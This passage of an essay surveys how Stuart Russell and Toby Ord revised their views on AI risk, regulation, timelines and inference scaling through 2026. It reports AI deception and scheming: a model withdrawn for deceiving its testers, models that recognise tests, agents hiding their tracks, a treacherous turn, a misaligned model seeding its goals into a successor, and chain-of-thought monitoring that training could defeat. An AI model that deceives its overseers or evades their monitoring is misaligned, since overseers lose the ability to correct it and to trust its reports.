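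Russell's view of scaling has hardly changed. In Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, an interview ahead of India's AI summit in February 2026, he said that he had "never bought into the scaling argument" and that learning from so much data was very inefficient. He gave ERR Novaator a deeper reason for doubt. Training a neural network amounts to adjusting a circuit, but engineers stopped wiring circuits for each new calculation once they had computers that could run programs. Developers still train circuits because a small change usually breaks a program, so a training procedure cannot improve it little by little. Russell wonders whether someone could design a programming language whose programs can be improved this way, and complains that the industry has rushed ahead with the first idea that more or less worked.

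The events of 2026 count against some of this scepticism. Agents that manage hours of work have begun to provide the third breakthrough Russell asked for. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, a language model has also made a major discovery, though a proof does not require decades of building instruments and running experiments, as LIGO did. He gave the 25 percent estimate months before OpenAI announced the proof, and it is unclear whether he would give the same number now.

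Russell still thinks of language models as imitators. In February he told Lrytas' *Ekspertas* (2026) that companies are building imitators of humans, so the natural way to use them is to replace humans. This time he was talking about jobs, and he did not repeat his argument about acquired goals. He did not repeat it to Handelsblatt either, although the interviewer asked about both language models and the danger of extinction. This does not mean he has withdrawn the argument, and he has since become more concerned about what agents might do. He told ERR Novaator that agents that steal information have so far been as naive as children robbing a bank, but that it is only a matter of time before they can hide their tracks well enough.

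If so, developers will need to discover what goal a model is pursuing before it learns to conceal that goal. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The tests show that developers can sometimes catch bad behaviour before release, which is more than his 2023 testimony might suggest. But tests of a model's behaviour do not reveal which goal lay behind the deception, or whether a model that passes has a better goal or has only recognised the test.

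## Russell's demands on regulators and developers

Russell wants the law to require developers to show that an AI system is safe before they put it on the market, because nobody can look inside a language model and find out what goals it is pursuing. He presented this principle to the US Senate in July 2023. He later proposed a list of things that no AI system may do and a limit on the yearly risk of human extinction.

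### The Senate recommendations

The testimony in which Russell described Sydney's declarations of love ends with his proposals for new laws. His centre at Berkeley published it as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). Some commentators had called AI impossible to regulate. Russell answered that governments already regulate nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches, and that in each case the provider must show that the product meets set criteria before selling it. He recommended:

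- Licences for AI providers, and a register of their hardware, their software and possibly their largest training runs. Other rules are hard to enforce without these. Russell thought the burden could be light, since an American restaurant needs about ten permits and some 50,000 new ones open every year.
- Access for researchers to systems that large numbers of people use. He suspects that social media algorithms push people towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict, but the companies' secrecy prevents the experiments that would test this.
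- Precise definitions of fairness, so that companies cannot simply say that many definitions are possible.
- Labels on machine-made content, to limit disinformation, and an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a machine.
- A ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people. This would cover civilian devices too, such as a security camera with a gun.
- Removal from the market of any system that copies itself, breaks into other computers, guides people in making biological or chemical weapons, or defames real people. The threat would give developers a reason to make their systems predictable.
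- A reliable way to shut down a system and all its copies, which the provider must use if, for example, the system starts copying itself.
- A federal AI agency that can write rules itself, because Congress cannot keep up with the technology. The European Union had to add a whole section to its draft AI Act when language models appeared.
- An international coordinating body. Every country wants AI to stay under human control, so Russell thought agreement should be possible, as it was on the gases that destroy the ozone layer.
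- More public money for safety research, most of which foundations and private donors were funding.

None of this would stop someone who ignored the law and ran a dangerous program. Russell therefore proposed changing the chips so that at first they would run only software with an authorised producer's digital signature, and later only software that came with its own proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro published a similar plan six weeks later.

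### Red lines

Russell admitted in July that nobody knew how to write a rule that would forbid exactly those systems that threaten humanity's existence. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, he suggested that regulators could at least require proof that a system will not cross "red lines" by doing certain obviously unacceptable things. His examples were copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information and defaming real people. *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety* (Gu, 2025) reports that he explained the reasoning more simply in Hong Kong in January 2025. He said that general-purpose AI can fail in too many ways for anyone to define safety in full, but people can still name some kinds of behaviour that they will not accept.

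The idea of red lines has spread to international bodies. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists self-replication, breaking into computers and helping to develop weapons of mass destruction as red lines. A post on the AI site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines red lines much as Russell does and says they should require proof in advance.

Some of these lines would be much easier to enforce than others. To stop a model copying itself, a developer could run it on a computer that blocks access to its own files, and prove that the block works by checking the ordinary software around the model, without having to understand the model itself. Defamation is harder to prevent because it depends on whether a sentence about a real person is true, which the surrounding software cannot determine. If regulators took Russell's fourth line literally, they could not approve any chatbot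 that talks freely about living people.

Russell called the red lines necessary but not sufficient. His 2023 list omits persuasion, for example, yet in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, an interview from September 2026, he imagined AI systems persuading Americans and Chinese to hate and fear each other until they fought a nuclear war.

Freely downloadable models are another weak point. Russell wanted every copy to register itself and to contain code that a regulator could use to shut it down. But he told the senators that users can easily remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and they could presumably remove the shutdown code too. By November 2026 he was relying on hardware to make shutdown possible. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports that he warned such models could within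 a year be as dangerous as arming billions of people, and that he proposed a lock that manufacturers would build into chips and nobody could remove. He told ERR Novaator that a universal off switch would need a cryptographic code that a misbehaving model could not crack or delete when it copied itself.

### One in a hundred million

A regulator would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Russell answered by comparing AI with nuclear power in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), an interview with Damian Whitworth. If people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a meltdown each year, he said, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. According to Shortform's summary of a podcast from the same month, this limit is also yearly.

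The heads of AI companies have given far higher figures. The interview quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 25 percent, Elon Musk at 20 percent and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10 percent. In November 2026 Russell told NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* that chief executives' estimates ranged from 10 to 50 percent. These are personal guesses, and some cover any catastrophic harm to humanity, not only extinction.

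Russell told Whitworth that today's systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". That corresponds to a real risk of about 0.1 percent a year, or roughly a 10 percent risk spread evenly over a century. If most of the danger comes in the single year when somebody launches a superintelligence, he has greatly understated his case, because a 10 percent risk in one year is 10 million times the looser of his two limits.

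Russell's starting figure for a meltdown is also debatable. American regulators' limit for damage to a reactor core is 1 in 10,000 a year, a thousand times higher than his. With that limit and the same ratios, his maximum acceptable risk would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. A 10 percent risk would still be at least 10,000 times too high, so his conclusion holds.

It would be hard to show that any system meets the limit. If a superintelligence ran for a hundred years without a disaster, that record would justify 95 percent confidence only that the yearly risk was below about 3 percent. Nuclear engineers reach much smaller numbers because they know how a reactor works and can calculate how often each valve and pump fails and how those failures combine. Nobody can yet do this for a language model.

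Russell had compared the AI race to Russian roulette by 2024, and he did so again in February 2026, speaking to AFP in New Delhi. With one bullet in six chambers, the risk is about 17 percent, in the middle of the range Whitworth quotes. Fortune (2026) reported that Russell feared companies would build systems able to overpower their creators and that human civilisation would be "collateral damage". He believed that each of the main chief executives wanted to disarm but could not do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its leader. Bostrom objects that people who refuse to play Russian roulette die anyway, but that doesn't address Russell's point that the players cannot stop by themselves.

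Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) has since made the same kind of comparison, asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

### Making AI safe, or making safe AI

Russell's slogan for what developers should do differently is *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*, which is also the title of a London Futurists podcast episode. He used the same contrast as the title of an essay supporting red lines, and the blog post *Red Lines* (2025) reproduces part of that essay.

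Companies train a powerful model first, then try to make it safe by correcting its behaviour. They use people's rankings and may also have the model criticise its own answers according to written principles. Russell told the Senate that if these methods were nuclear reactors, they would "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". According to Tanit Koch, a columnist for The New World, Russell said that developers grow these systems instead of designing them and haven't "the faintest idea" how they work. He cited transcripts in which a chatbot that knew a child was suicidal offered to keep the child company during the suicide.

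To make safe AI, engineers would choose a design from which they could work out in advance what the system will and won't do. Russell's testimony names four lines of research:

- Systems that learn human preferences. These include "assistance games", the mathematical form of the remedy in *Human Compatible*.
- Systems that can reason only by sound rules of logic or probability, which he says would be unable to deceive people or give wrong answers.
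- Systems made of parts with a clear meaning, so that engineers can derive the behaviour of the whole from the behaviour of the parts.
- Methods for proving that software does what its specification requires, which AI researchers seldom use.

Today's language models come from the first approach, and their developers cannot prove much about them. If regulators demanded proof, companies would have to withdraw products that hundreds of millions of people use. Dean Ball made a similar objection to Tegmark, that nobody can prove a negative. Russell anticipated the objection in his testimony, where he wrote that providers must show that their systems meet the criteria, and "If that's not possible, so be it." He accepts that the rule might keep present systems off the market, but blames the systems rather than the rule. He also expects the rule to make companies pay for research into predictable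 AI, because they could not sell anything without it.

That reply is consistent, but his comparisons don't all support the same standard. Drug companies run trials and report how often patients suffer side effects, but they don't prove that a medicine is harmless. If Russell would accept similar evidence, some language models might pass for some uses. Requiring mathematical proof would hold chatbots to a stricter standard than medicines. He could defend that standard by pointing out that a bad medicine harms only the people who take it.

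### What happened to the book's remedy

In *Human Compatible*, Russell mainly asked researchers to build a different kind of machine. Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Stuart Russell on the flaws that make today’s AI architecture unsafe*, similarly presented his work as a new approach that could correct a basic flaw in machine learning. Since ChatGPT, he has put much more effort into asking governments to keep the existing kind of machine off the market. *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (2023), from his centre, describes how policy, which the centre had discussed hypothetically for years, was becoming real. In the year to April 2023, Russell met officials or legislators from at least half a dozen countries.

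Time pressure explains much of Russell's demands, since a law can take effect before safety research is finished. He told Time magazine that what matters is whether general-purpose AI arrives before or after people work out how to make it safe, and rapid progress has made him more pessimistic.

Russell has not dropped the remedy, assistance games, which the centre's 2023 report still lists first among its research topics. But in the Senate testimony he mentions them only as one example within one of the four lines of research, and he says in a footnote that the technology is far from ready for the law to require it. His own research has also branched out. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the fellowship he received in 2022 supports work on AI that stores knowledge explicitly and reasons about it using probabilities. This work belongs to the third line of research, and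 he began it before ChatGPT came out.

The same footnote says that training a chatbot on people's rankings is a special case of an assistance game, yet Russell considers that training unsafe. The developer uses the rankings to estimate what people like, then trains the model to score as highly as possible on that estimate, as if it were exact. This removes the machine's uncertainty about what people like, on which the book's remedy depends.

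Russell returned to the idea in the autumn of 2026. In the interview where he welcomed OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, he said he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. People take the term to mean building machines that know exactly what we want, which he called unattainable. A month later he told ERR Novaator that AI should never be completely certain of its objective and that, when it lacks information, it should put humanity's interests ahead of its user's. He has therefore kept claim 7, although he now spends more of his time on regulation.

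### Slowing down and promising in 2026

When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Russell gave him qualified support. In the NDTV interview that month, Russell said that a driver heading for a cliff at 60 miles an hour does not solve the problem by slowing to 40. He wanted "a barrier across the track" that a company may pass only after demonstrating that its system is safe, and he thought Amodei was really asking for this. That interpretation was generous, since Amodei rejected a halt two months later. Russell was pleased that Altman and Musk had agreed with Amodei and disappointed that Mark Zuckerberg and President Trump had not.

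Russell also rejected the theory that companies talk about extinction to raise their share prices. Altman was already talking about it in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and in 1951, when there were no technology companies to invest in, Alan Turing expected machines to take control eventually. Russell complained that the companies are in effect asking governments to stop them, and that governments respond by offering tax breaks and data centres.

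Russell had little faith in voluntary promises from the beginning. In July 2023, days after the leading AI companies announced a set of them, he pointed out that the companies had listed several kinds of unacceptable behaviour but promised only to "give significant attention" to them. It is unclear what he thinks of the White House accord of September 2026, but the accord has the same defect, since it sets no penalties.

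Earlier that year Russell had seen some hope of binding rules. Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, an account of a podcast recorded in June, reports that the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release because it could carry out cyberattacks. This was close to the removal from the market that Russell had recommended in 2023. Russell also told Gilman that the White House was discussing with the companies a system like the one for approving medicines, and that such talks would have been unthinkable six months before. The government lifted the suspension a couple of weeks later.

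At India's AI summit in February, Russell asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. According to NDTV, one chief executive had told him privately that the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster, because governments would then regulate. Russell told Gilman that such a disaster might, for example, be a cyberattack that shuts down a country's power grid or banks for weeks.

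Russell has since given a reason not to count on such a warning. In September he argued that an AI system has no incentive to cause a catastrophe that people could recover from, because governments would respond by shutting AI down. A system acting deliberately would wait until nobody could regain control. This argument applies claim 3, the treacherous turn, to politics. A recoverable catastrophe would have to come from people misusing AI, or from a system unable to predict how governments would react.

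## Ord's reassessment of AI risk, 2024–2026

Toby Ord has revised his argument more explicitly than Bostrom, Russell or Tegmark. In a talk in February 2024, he reviewed the largest risks in *The Precipice* and concluded that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and changes in AI had raised the risk in some ways and lowered it in others. He left his estimate of the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 (claim 8). By July 2026 he wanted a moratorium on superintelligence, although he expected transformative AI to take longer than many people in the field did.

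### What language models changed

*The Precipice* relied on what Ord calls the classical threat scenario, in which a reward-seeking agent resists being switched off. He credits the scenario to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. A language model that only continues text is not an agent, so Ord told his audience that the scenario "doesn't directly apply" to it.

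Ord expected people to build powerful agents out of language models anyway, but they had a choice, and that opened up two possibilities. A company could first build an AGI that was not an agent and use it to work out how to make agents safe. Or governments could ban advanced agents while still letting people benefit from other systems. Neither has happened, and by 2026 companies were rushing to build and sell agents.

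Language models have also learned a great deal about human values, as Russell had predicted, whereas it was unclear how to teach them to a game-playing system. Ord points out that almost all fiction is about people acting on and judging one another, and that language models were trained on most of it. The difficulty now is getting the models to adopt those values.

This leaves claim 1, orthogonality, intact, because a system can know exactly what people value and still pursue something else. But it makes some of the older disaster scenarios less likely. For example, a language model asked to remove the acid from the oceans could point out that people would object to a method that would suffocate them.

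Ord's third point was that AI progress might slow near the human level. He was replying to Yudkowsky, who had expected AI to accelerate straight past human ability because nothing about that level is special to a machine. Ord argued that language models learn from text written by people, so training would bring them quickly towards human ability, where they might plateau. They could still know more subjects than any person and write faster. To surpass the best people in each subject, developers might need a new kind of training, and progress might then be slower.

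### An unchanged number

Ord thought the race between companies had become more dangerous. In 2019 it involved a few fairly small and cautious laboratories. Language models need so much computing power that these laboratories came to depend on some of the largest companies in the world, which wanted products quickly in return. In early 2023 Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build Sydney, a chatbot meant to compete with Google's search business.

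Russell's example was the chatbot's declarations of love, but Ord was struck by its threats, including one to kill an AI ethics researcher. He thought the chatbot was simulating a character who would behave that way, and did not conclude that it wanted revenge. He worried more about the companies, which might release risky systems, resist regulation and find it hard to stop if a model began to look dangerous.

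He weighed this against sixteen months of political change. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, had called AI an existential threat unless the world regulated it properly. President Biden had signed an order on the safety of the most advanced systems, and 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration at Britain's AI summit.

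Ord thought that the effect of language models was mixed, the racing was bad and the governance was good. He called the overall picture mixed and said that none of his rounded figures had moved very far. If he rounded to the nearest factor of ten, his estimate of 1 in 10 could stand for anything from about 3 to 32 percent, so the risk could have doubled without changing the number. The unchanged estimate therefore doesn't show that the good and bad changes cancelled out. It also excludes the danger that language models could help more people make biological weapons, because Ord counts this under pandemics.

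Some of the good news did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

### Lucky features of the technology

In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, asked Ord whether the risk was now higher or lower than 1 in 10. He said he was not sure. He called it a gift that AI had turned out to imitate human reasoning and values, and a second gift that it was not an agent by default. Developers had chosen this design because it was the easiest to build, not because it was safer, and Ord thought such accidents had affected safety more than any deliberate effort.

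This kind of good luck can end when developers change their methods. By then they were already relying more on reinforcement learning, which brings back part of the training Ord had worried about in 2020. By November 2025 he was describing goal-seeking and deceptive behaviour that this training had introduced. The classical scenario therefore fits the agents of 2026 better than the chatbots of early 2024, though both first learned from human writing.

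Ord described a milder problem in July 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. Developers sometimes use one language model to grade another's answers to open-ended questions. The grader can penalise only the mistakes it detects, so the other model may learn to be either accurate or vague. Ord found that answers were getting harder to fault, but he could not tell whether they were becoming more accurate or vaguer.

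Other mistakes were obvious. Ord asked a model about an orbit around the Earth five times as far out as the Moon, and its answer was that the Moon's pull there was stronger than the Earth's. When he questioned this, the model changed its answer to a thirtieth as strong. A colleague warned him that there would be other errors he could not see. If Ord remembered the corrected figure accurately, it may have been one of them, because the Earth has about 81 times the Moon's mass and the ratio would be about a fiftieth even with the Moon at its closest.

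### Testing the plateau

In 2024, Ord forecast that AI might level off near the human range unless developers found a new approach. Some evidence suggests that gains from the old approach, pretraining, were shrinking. OpenAI used about ten times as much computation for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, and Ord says it then launched the new model almost as if trying to bury the story. Others dispute that the gains had shrunk.

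By then developers had a new approach, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord says it raised models' scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from a few percent to nearly full marks between late 2024 and the end of 2025.

In 2026 an OpenAI model went beyond competition problems and disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *N* points on a flat surface can be exactly one centimetre apart. Points spaced evenly round a circle can give *N* such pairs, and a square grid gives slightly more. Erdős thought no arrangement could do much better than the grid, and mathematicians who had worked on the problem mostly agreed with him. The model found a better arrangement using ideas from a branch of mathematics that nobody had connected with the problem.

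OpenAI's announcement about Navier–Stokes came later the same year. AI has therefore not stopped at the human level in mathematics, and progress does not seem to have slowed. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes mounting evidence of acceleration. He recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 but called them "alien tools" two months later.

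The Erdős result impressed Ord, but he thinks inventing a new theory is a greater achievement than proving a theorem. Before Claude Shannon created information theory, nobody could state the questions it answers. Ord imagines a machine that can settle any mathematical statement in a microsecond. If it worked through all possible statements, the stars would burn out before it reached Erdős's conjecture, so somebody would still have to choose the questions. The Navier–Stokes result does not meet the higher standard of inventing a theory, because people had posed that problem long before.

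The forecast has held up better for tasks whose answers computers cannot check, where a plateau near or below the human level remains possible. Ord notes that a system learning to run a café by trial and error might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Wiblin describes experiments in which AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and paperwork at a real café and a shop, and reports that models still struggle with complicated practical work.

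However, imitating people does not in itself impose a strict limit. To predict the next entry in a weather diary, a model would have to forecast the weather, while the diarist only had to look out of the window. Human writing contains many facts that people observed but could not have predicted, so a perfect predictor of text would have to be better at prediction than they were.

### Planning without a date

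In his March essay *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argued that there is too little evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and he recommended planning for the whole range of plausible dates. The research organisation Forethought also published the essay in its newsletter.

Ord's own range is extremely wide. By "transformative AI" he means systems that are capable of taking over the world and have doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress, a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. The table compares his July 2026 forecast with his report of the forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AGI soon. The two forecasts may not be of exactly the same event.

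| | 10 percent chance within | 50 percent chance within | 90 percent chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | About 3 years | 12 years (2038) | More than 100 years |
| Kokotajlo | 9 months | 4 years | 14 years |

Ord gives several reasons for doubting the earlier dates. AI has reached nearly full marks on one test after another, but nobody knows how many more tests there are before AGI. Researchers also measure the length of the tasks AI can complete, but even if that trend continues perfectly, nobody knows what length would count as AGI. Companies have obtained more computing power partly by taking over chip production from other uses, such as phones, and this can continue only until they have taken all of it. Ord expects growth in computing power to slow around 2030.

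Ord's median of 2038 is his forecast for when transformative AI will exist, not just when the technology could be ready. He thinks there is at least a 10 percent chance that a treaty or some other decision not to build it will keep it from arriving by 2040. He complains that people who forecast what companies could build can never be proved wrong, since they can blame any delay on a pause.

Ord puts the chance that transformative AI takes more than a century at a little over 10 percent. Combined with claim 8, this forecast implies roughly a 1 in 9 chance of catastrophe if somebody builds such systems within the century, assuming they account for nearly all of the 1 in 10 risk over that period. Ord has not stated this figure himself. Tegmark's figure for highly advanced AI is 90 percent.

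The uncertainty affects what people should work on. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20 percent. A project that is useful only if this does not happen, but would then do ten times as much good as a project with immediate results, still has eight times the expected value. His example is writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect. He objects to advising everybody to work on projects that produce results within a year.

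Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that most people should still concentrate on the early dates. He argued that less will have changed by then, so it is easier to see what would help, and that much of that work will also be useful if AI arrives later. Ord agreed with nearly all of this but thought it did not apply to some people, such as those starting a career in government. He also thinks governments make a bigger mistake in the other direction, by ignoring the chance that AI arrives very soon. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists the 14 mistakes Ord sees most often, including treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

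Ord recorded the interview on 2 July, shortly before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and months before the Navier–Stokes announcement. It is unclear whether either event has changed his forecast dates.

### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

When 80,000 Hours asked whether AI systems that improve AI would cause an intelligence explosion, Ord first said no, then softened this to "unlikely". He still considers the possibility one of the biggest issues in AI.

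Part of Ord's doubt comes from how the idea of an intelligence explosion has changed. Irving Good's version began with a machine already more capable than the entire research community. Around 2000, Yudkowsky suggested that a much weaker program could start the process if it was good at rewriting its own code, and that the process might finish before anyone could intervene. The program's makers would therefore have had to get human values exactly right in advance, for a system that might not yet understand English.

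In today's version, thousands of people and AI systems work together, and the AI systems gradually take on more of the work. Ord thinks this is somewhat safer, because people can watch what happens and correct mistakes.

He also thinks programming is too small a part of AI research for its automation to matter as much as people expect. If programming were 40 percent of the work on a new model and AI made it instantaneous, the other 60 percent would take as long as before, so research would be only about 1.7 times as fast. That other work includes deciding what to try and having original ideas on the scale of the neural network, which Ord says come along about once a decade. Even if AI could do all of the research, progress might level off instead of accelerating. He cites his colleague Tom Davidson, who thinks the most likely result is about five years of progress in one year, followed by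 a slowdown.

A burst that short could still be dangerous, and Ord gives four reasons:

- AI might speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety.
- A misaligned model could secretly build its own goals into its successor.
- Society would have less time to learn from the mistakes of weaker systems, as it did with slow early cars.
- A company with a one-year lead could suddenly be five years ahead, which gives everyone a stronger reason to race.

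### A moratorium instead of a pause

Ord told 80,000 Hours that he had signed both the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter and its later statement on superintelligence. He signed the letter because of a principle he had endorsed at a conference at Asilomar in California, that people should plan for advanced AI with care in proportion to its importance. In 2023 the leading companies' alignment teams had around ten people each, which he thought was far too few.

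Ord now prefers the word "moratorium" to the letter's "pause", because a pause suggests that development will resume after a set time, whereas a moratorium continues until somebody makes a good case for ending it. He compares it to a family that decides not to go skydiving. A child can later change the parents' minds with evidence that skydiving is safe, but the family does not go just because six months have passed. He also wants at least half the people on Earth to think superintelligence is a good idea before anyone builds it.

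Ord illustrates the stakes with someone who is 99 percent sure that AI will not cause extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, the remaining 1 percent chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Ord says this is more than World War II killed, but it is roughly equal to common estimates of the war's toll, which run from about 70 to 85 million. His own estimate of the risk is 1 in 10, which by the same calculation gives up to 800 million expected deaths. The true figure would be lower, because his estimate covers existential catastrophes, some of which leave people alive.

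Bostrom could use the same method to argue for haste. At the death rate he cites, 80 million people die in less than 16 months. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all those deaths, someone who counts only people now alive should not accept a delay longer than that to remove one percentage point of risk. Ord can reject that limit because he also counts future generations.

Ord and Bostrom also disagree about what happens once a moratorium begins. Ord accepts that it could provoke a backlash, or that companies could stockpile chips and race ahead when it ended. But he thinks it would probably become easier to maintain as investors wrote off their losses and people got used to it. Bostrom fears that a moratorium that became easier to maintain might never end.

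Ord does not know where the line should be. He suggests a ceiling on capability, a limit on how much it may rise each year, or a cap on the computation that companies use to automate AI research. A panel of five judges could decide the hard cases.

Ord thinks America and China could eventually agree to such a deal. If either country came close to a technology that would disarm the other, its rival would have a strong reason to threaten nuclear war before the technology was ready, so racing to build it is a poor strategy. To show that verification is possible, he recalls that the superpowers once sawed bombers in half on the runway where the other side's spy planes could see them. He suggests that America and China could each bring a million AI chips to Geneva, test them, and destroy them or hand them to an international body.

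But equal cuts favour whichever country has more chips. If one side had ten million and the other three million, giving up a million each would increase the larger side's advantage from 3.3 to 4.5 times. The country that was behind would probably demand a different ratio, and would need to know how many chips its rival had left.

Ord expects the political will to come from fear. He followed the early Covid figures and cancelled his American book tour, but only about two weeks later anybody would have done the same. He thinks the danger from AI will become just as obvious if progress is gradual. Some evidence for this soon followed. Within months of the attack on Hugging Face, the heads of several AI companies called for slower progress.

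Ord drew a less encouraging lesson from the same pandemic in his 2024 talk. People united against Covid for a few months, then divided along existing political lines, and Britain and America spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

Ord would start with a much narrower ban. Researchers can read a reasoning model's chain of thought and look for signs of deception. Nobody planned this as a safety measure, and Ord calls it "manna from heaven". Developers could lose this ability by building models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down, or by training a model to produce innocent-looking chains of thought, which might teach it to leave out whatever they would object to.

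Ord guesses that companies might give up readable reasoning to halve their computing costs, a saving they regularly achieve in other ways. He thinks a published method that made models' reasoning unreadable and gave them a real advantage might be the worst piece of research ever done.

Ord hopes that researchers will come to find such work shameful. He compares this to the taboo on nuclear weapons, which grew stronger with each war in which nobody used them. He also points out that intellectuals a century ago expected everyone to practise eugenics once it was possible, but that people now have the technology and do not want to use it.

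That example leaves out the role of law. Many countries ban human cloning, and China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui after he announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018. Cloning a person also offers little commercial advantage, while a cheaper or more capable model could be worth billions. Ord suggests that companies could promise not to be the first to use unreadable reasoning, but admits it may be hard to check whether they have kept their word. A company could use such a model internally for months before anyone outside found out, so the promise would probably need inspectors or protected whistleblowers.

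## Ord on inference scaling and governance

Since January 2025 Ord has written a series of essays about what happens when developers improve their AI systems by spending more on inference, which means running a trained model, instead of on training. Researchers can read a model's chain of thought, but each word of it adds to the company's inference costs. Ord argues that recent progress depends on costs that are growing too fast to last, and that some rules for AI will work less well as spending moves from training to inference.

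### A million times the computation

The series begins with *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025). Many people in AI treat the "scaling laws", the smooth relationships between the resources developers put into a model and its errors, as proof that making models bigger works well. Ord looks at how slowly the errors fall. In a 2020 study by OpenAI, a language model's loss *L*, its average penalty for predicting the next piece of text badly, depends on the training computation *C* as

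*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply the computation by 2^20, or about a million, because (2^20)^(−0.05) = 1/2. Halving the loss again takes another factor of a million. By the same study's figures, a developer who is short of data rather than chips needs about 2,000 times as much text for each halving.

Companies have managed such increases because they started small. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training computation was growing fourfold a year, which is a factor of a million over ten years. Better methods were also cutting the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. But Ord notes that these methods leave the exponent unchanged, so the next halving still takes a million times as much computation as the last.

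The figure sounds worse than it is, because the loss is a logarithm. When it falls from 6 to 3, the probability the model typically assigns to the correct continuation rises from about 0.25 percent to 5 percent, a twentyfold improvement. Ord also accepts that a model's practical value may grow much faster than any technical score. A system that could do half of all human work would justify enormous spending. He concludes that scaling has been predictable but very inefficient. People learn from far less text, so better methods must be possible, and if somebody finds one, companies could immediately use it in the huge data centres they built for the old methods.

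*Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart*, from the same month, is about the charts companies use to advertise inference. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a forum discussion of the essays, says that these charts can be highly misleading. Each step to the right multiplies the cost by the same factor, so a straight line looks like steady progress while the cost grows exponentially. Typically, 100 times as much inference raises a model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 20 to 80 percent. If an answer costs 1 cent at 20 percent, it costs 10 cents at 50 percent and a dollar at 80 percent. An early version of OpenAI's o3 wrote about as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one puzzle. Ord told 80,000 Hours that his ten-year-old could solve it and that he thought a stranger online would do it for less than $5.

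### Paying for every answer

A company pays for training once and for inference every time somebody uses the model. An appendix to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) gives the total computation, leaving out the later stages of training, as roughly

*ND* + *dNI*

Here *N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, *D* is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in its training text, *d* is the number of answers it gives, and *I* is the number of tokens in each answer. For a model like GPT-4, Ord takes *N* as 10^12, *D* as 10^13 and *I* as 1,000. The model can then give ten billion answers before they use as much computing power as its training did. If each answer takes 10,000 times as many tokens, that number falls to a million.

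Suppose a heavily trained AI system can do a skilled person's job for $1 an hour. Its developer would run as many copies as possible and spend the profits on chips to run more. Now suppose the developer skips a 10,000-fold increase in training and gets the same ability by using 10,000 times as much inference. The system would cost $10,000 an hour, so nearly every employer would keep the human worker.

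The example makes two simplifications that largely cancel out. Developers normally divide extra training computation evenly between a larger model and more text, so 10,000 times the training gives a model 100 times as large, which costs 100 times as much to run. But Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference helps only about as much as a fivefold increase in training, so matching 10,000 times the training would take about 500,000 times the inference. With both corrections, the second worker still costs about 5,000 times as much as the first.

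Ord thinks it could be useful if the first systems with human-level ability cost more than human workers. Researchers could then study the systems, and world leaders could watch them work, before the technology changed society. Fewer copies could also run at once. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks on the day a company finishes training.

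But users would no longer all get the same quality. Ord quotes Andy Warhol's remark that a president and a bum on the corner drink the same Coca-Cola, and says AI was similar when everyone could have the best assistant for about a dollar a day. By early 2025 OpenAI was charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference. The extra inference helps most on problems with checkable answers and on work that takes people a long time.

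### Thresholds, thieves and open models

Several laws require extra oversight for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26 in California's SB 53 and President Biden's revoked order. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations, which is below all of these thresholds. With 10,000 times as much inference, it might perform like a model trained with 10^27. Someone who needed this performance for only a few important tasks could afford it.

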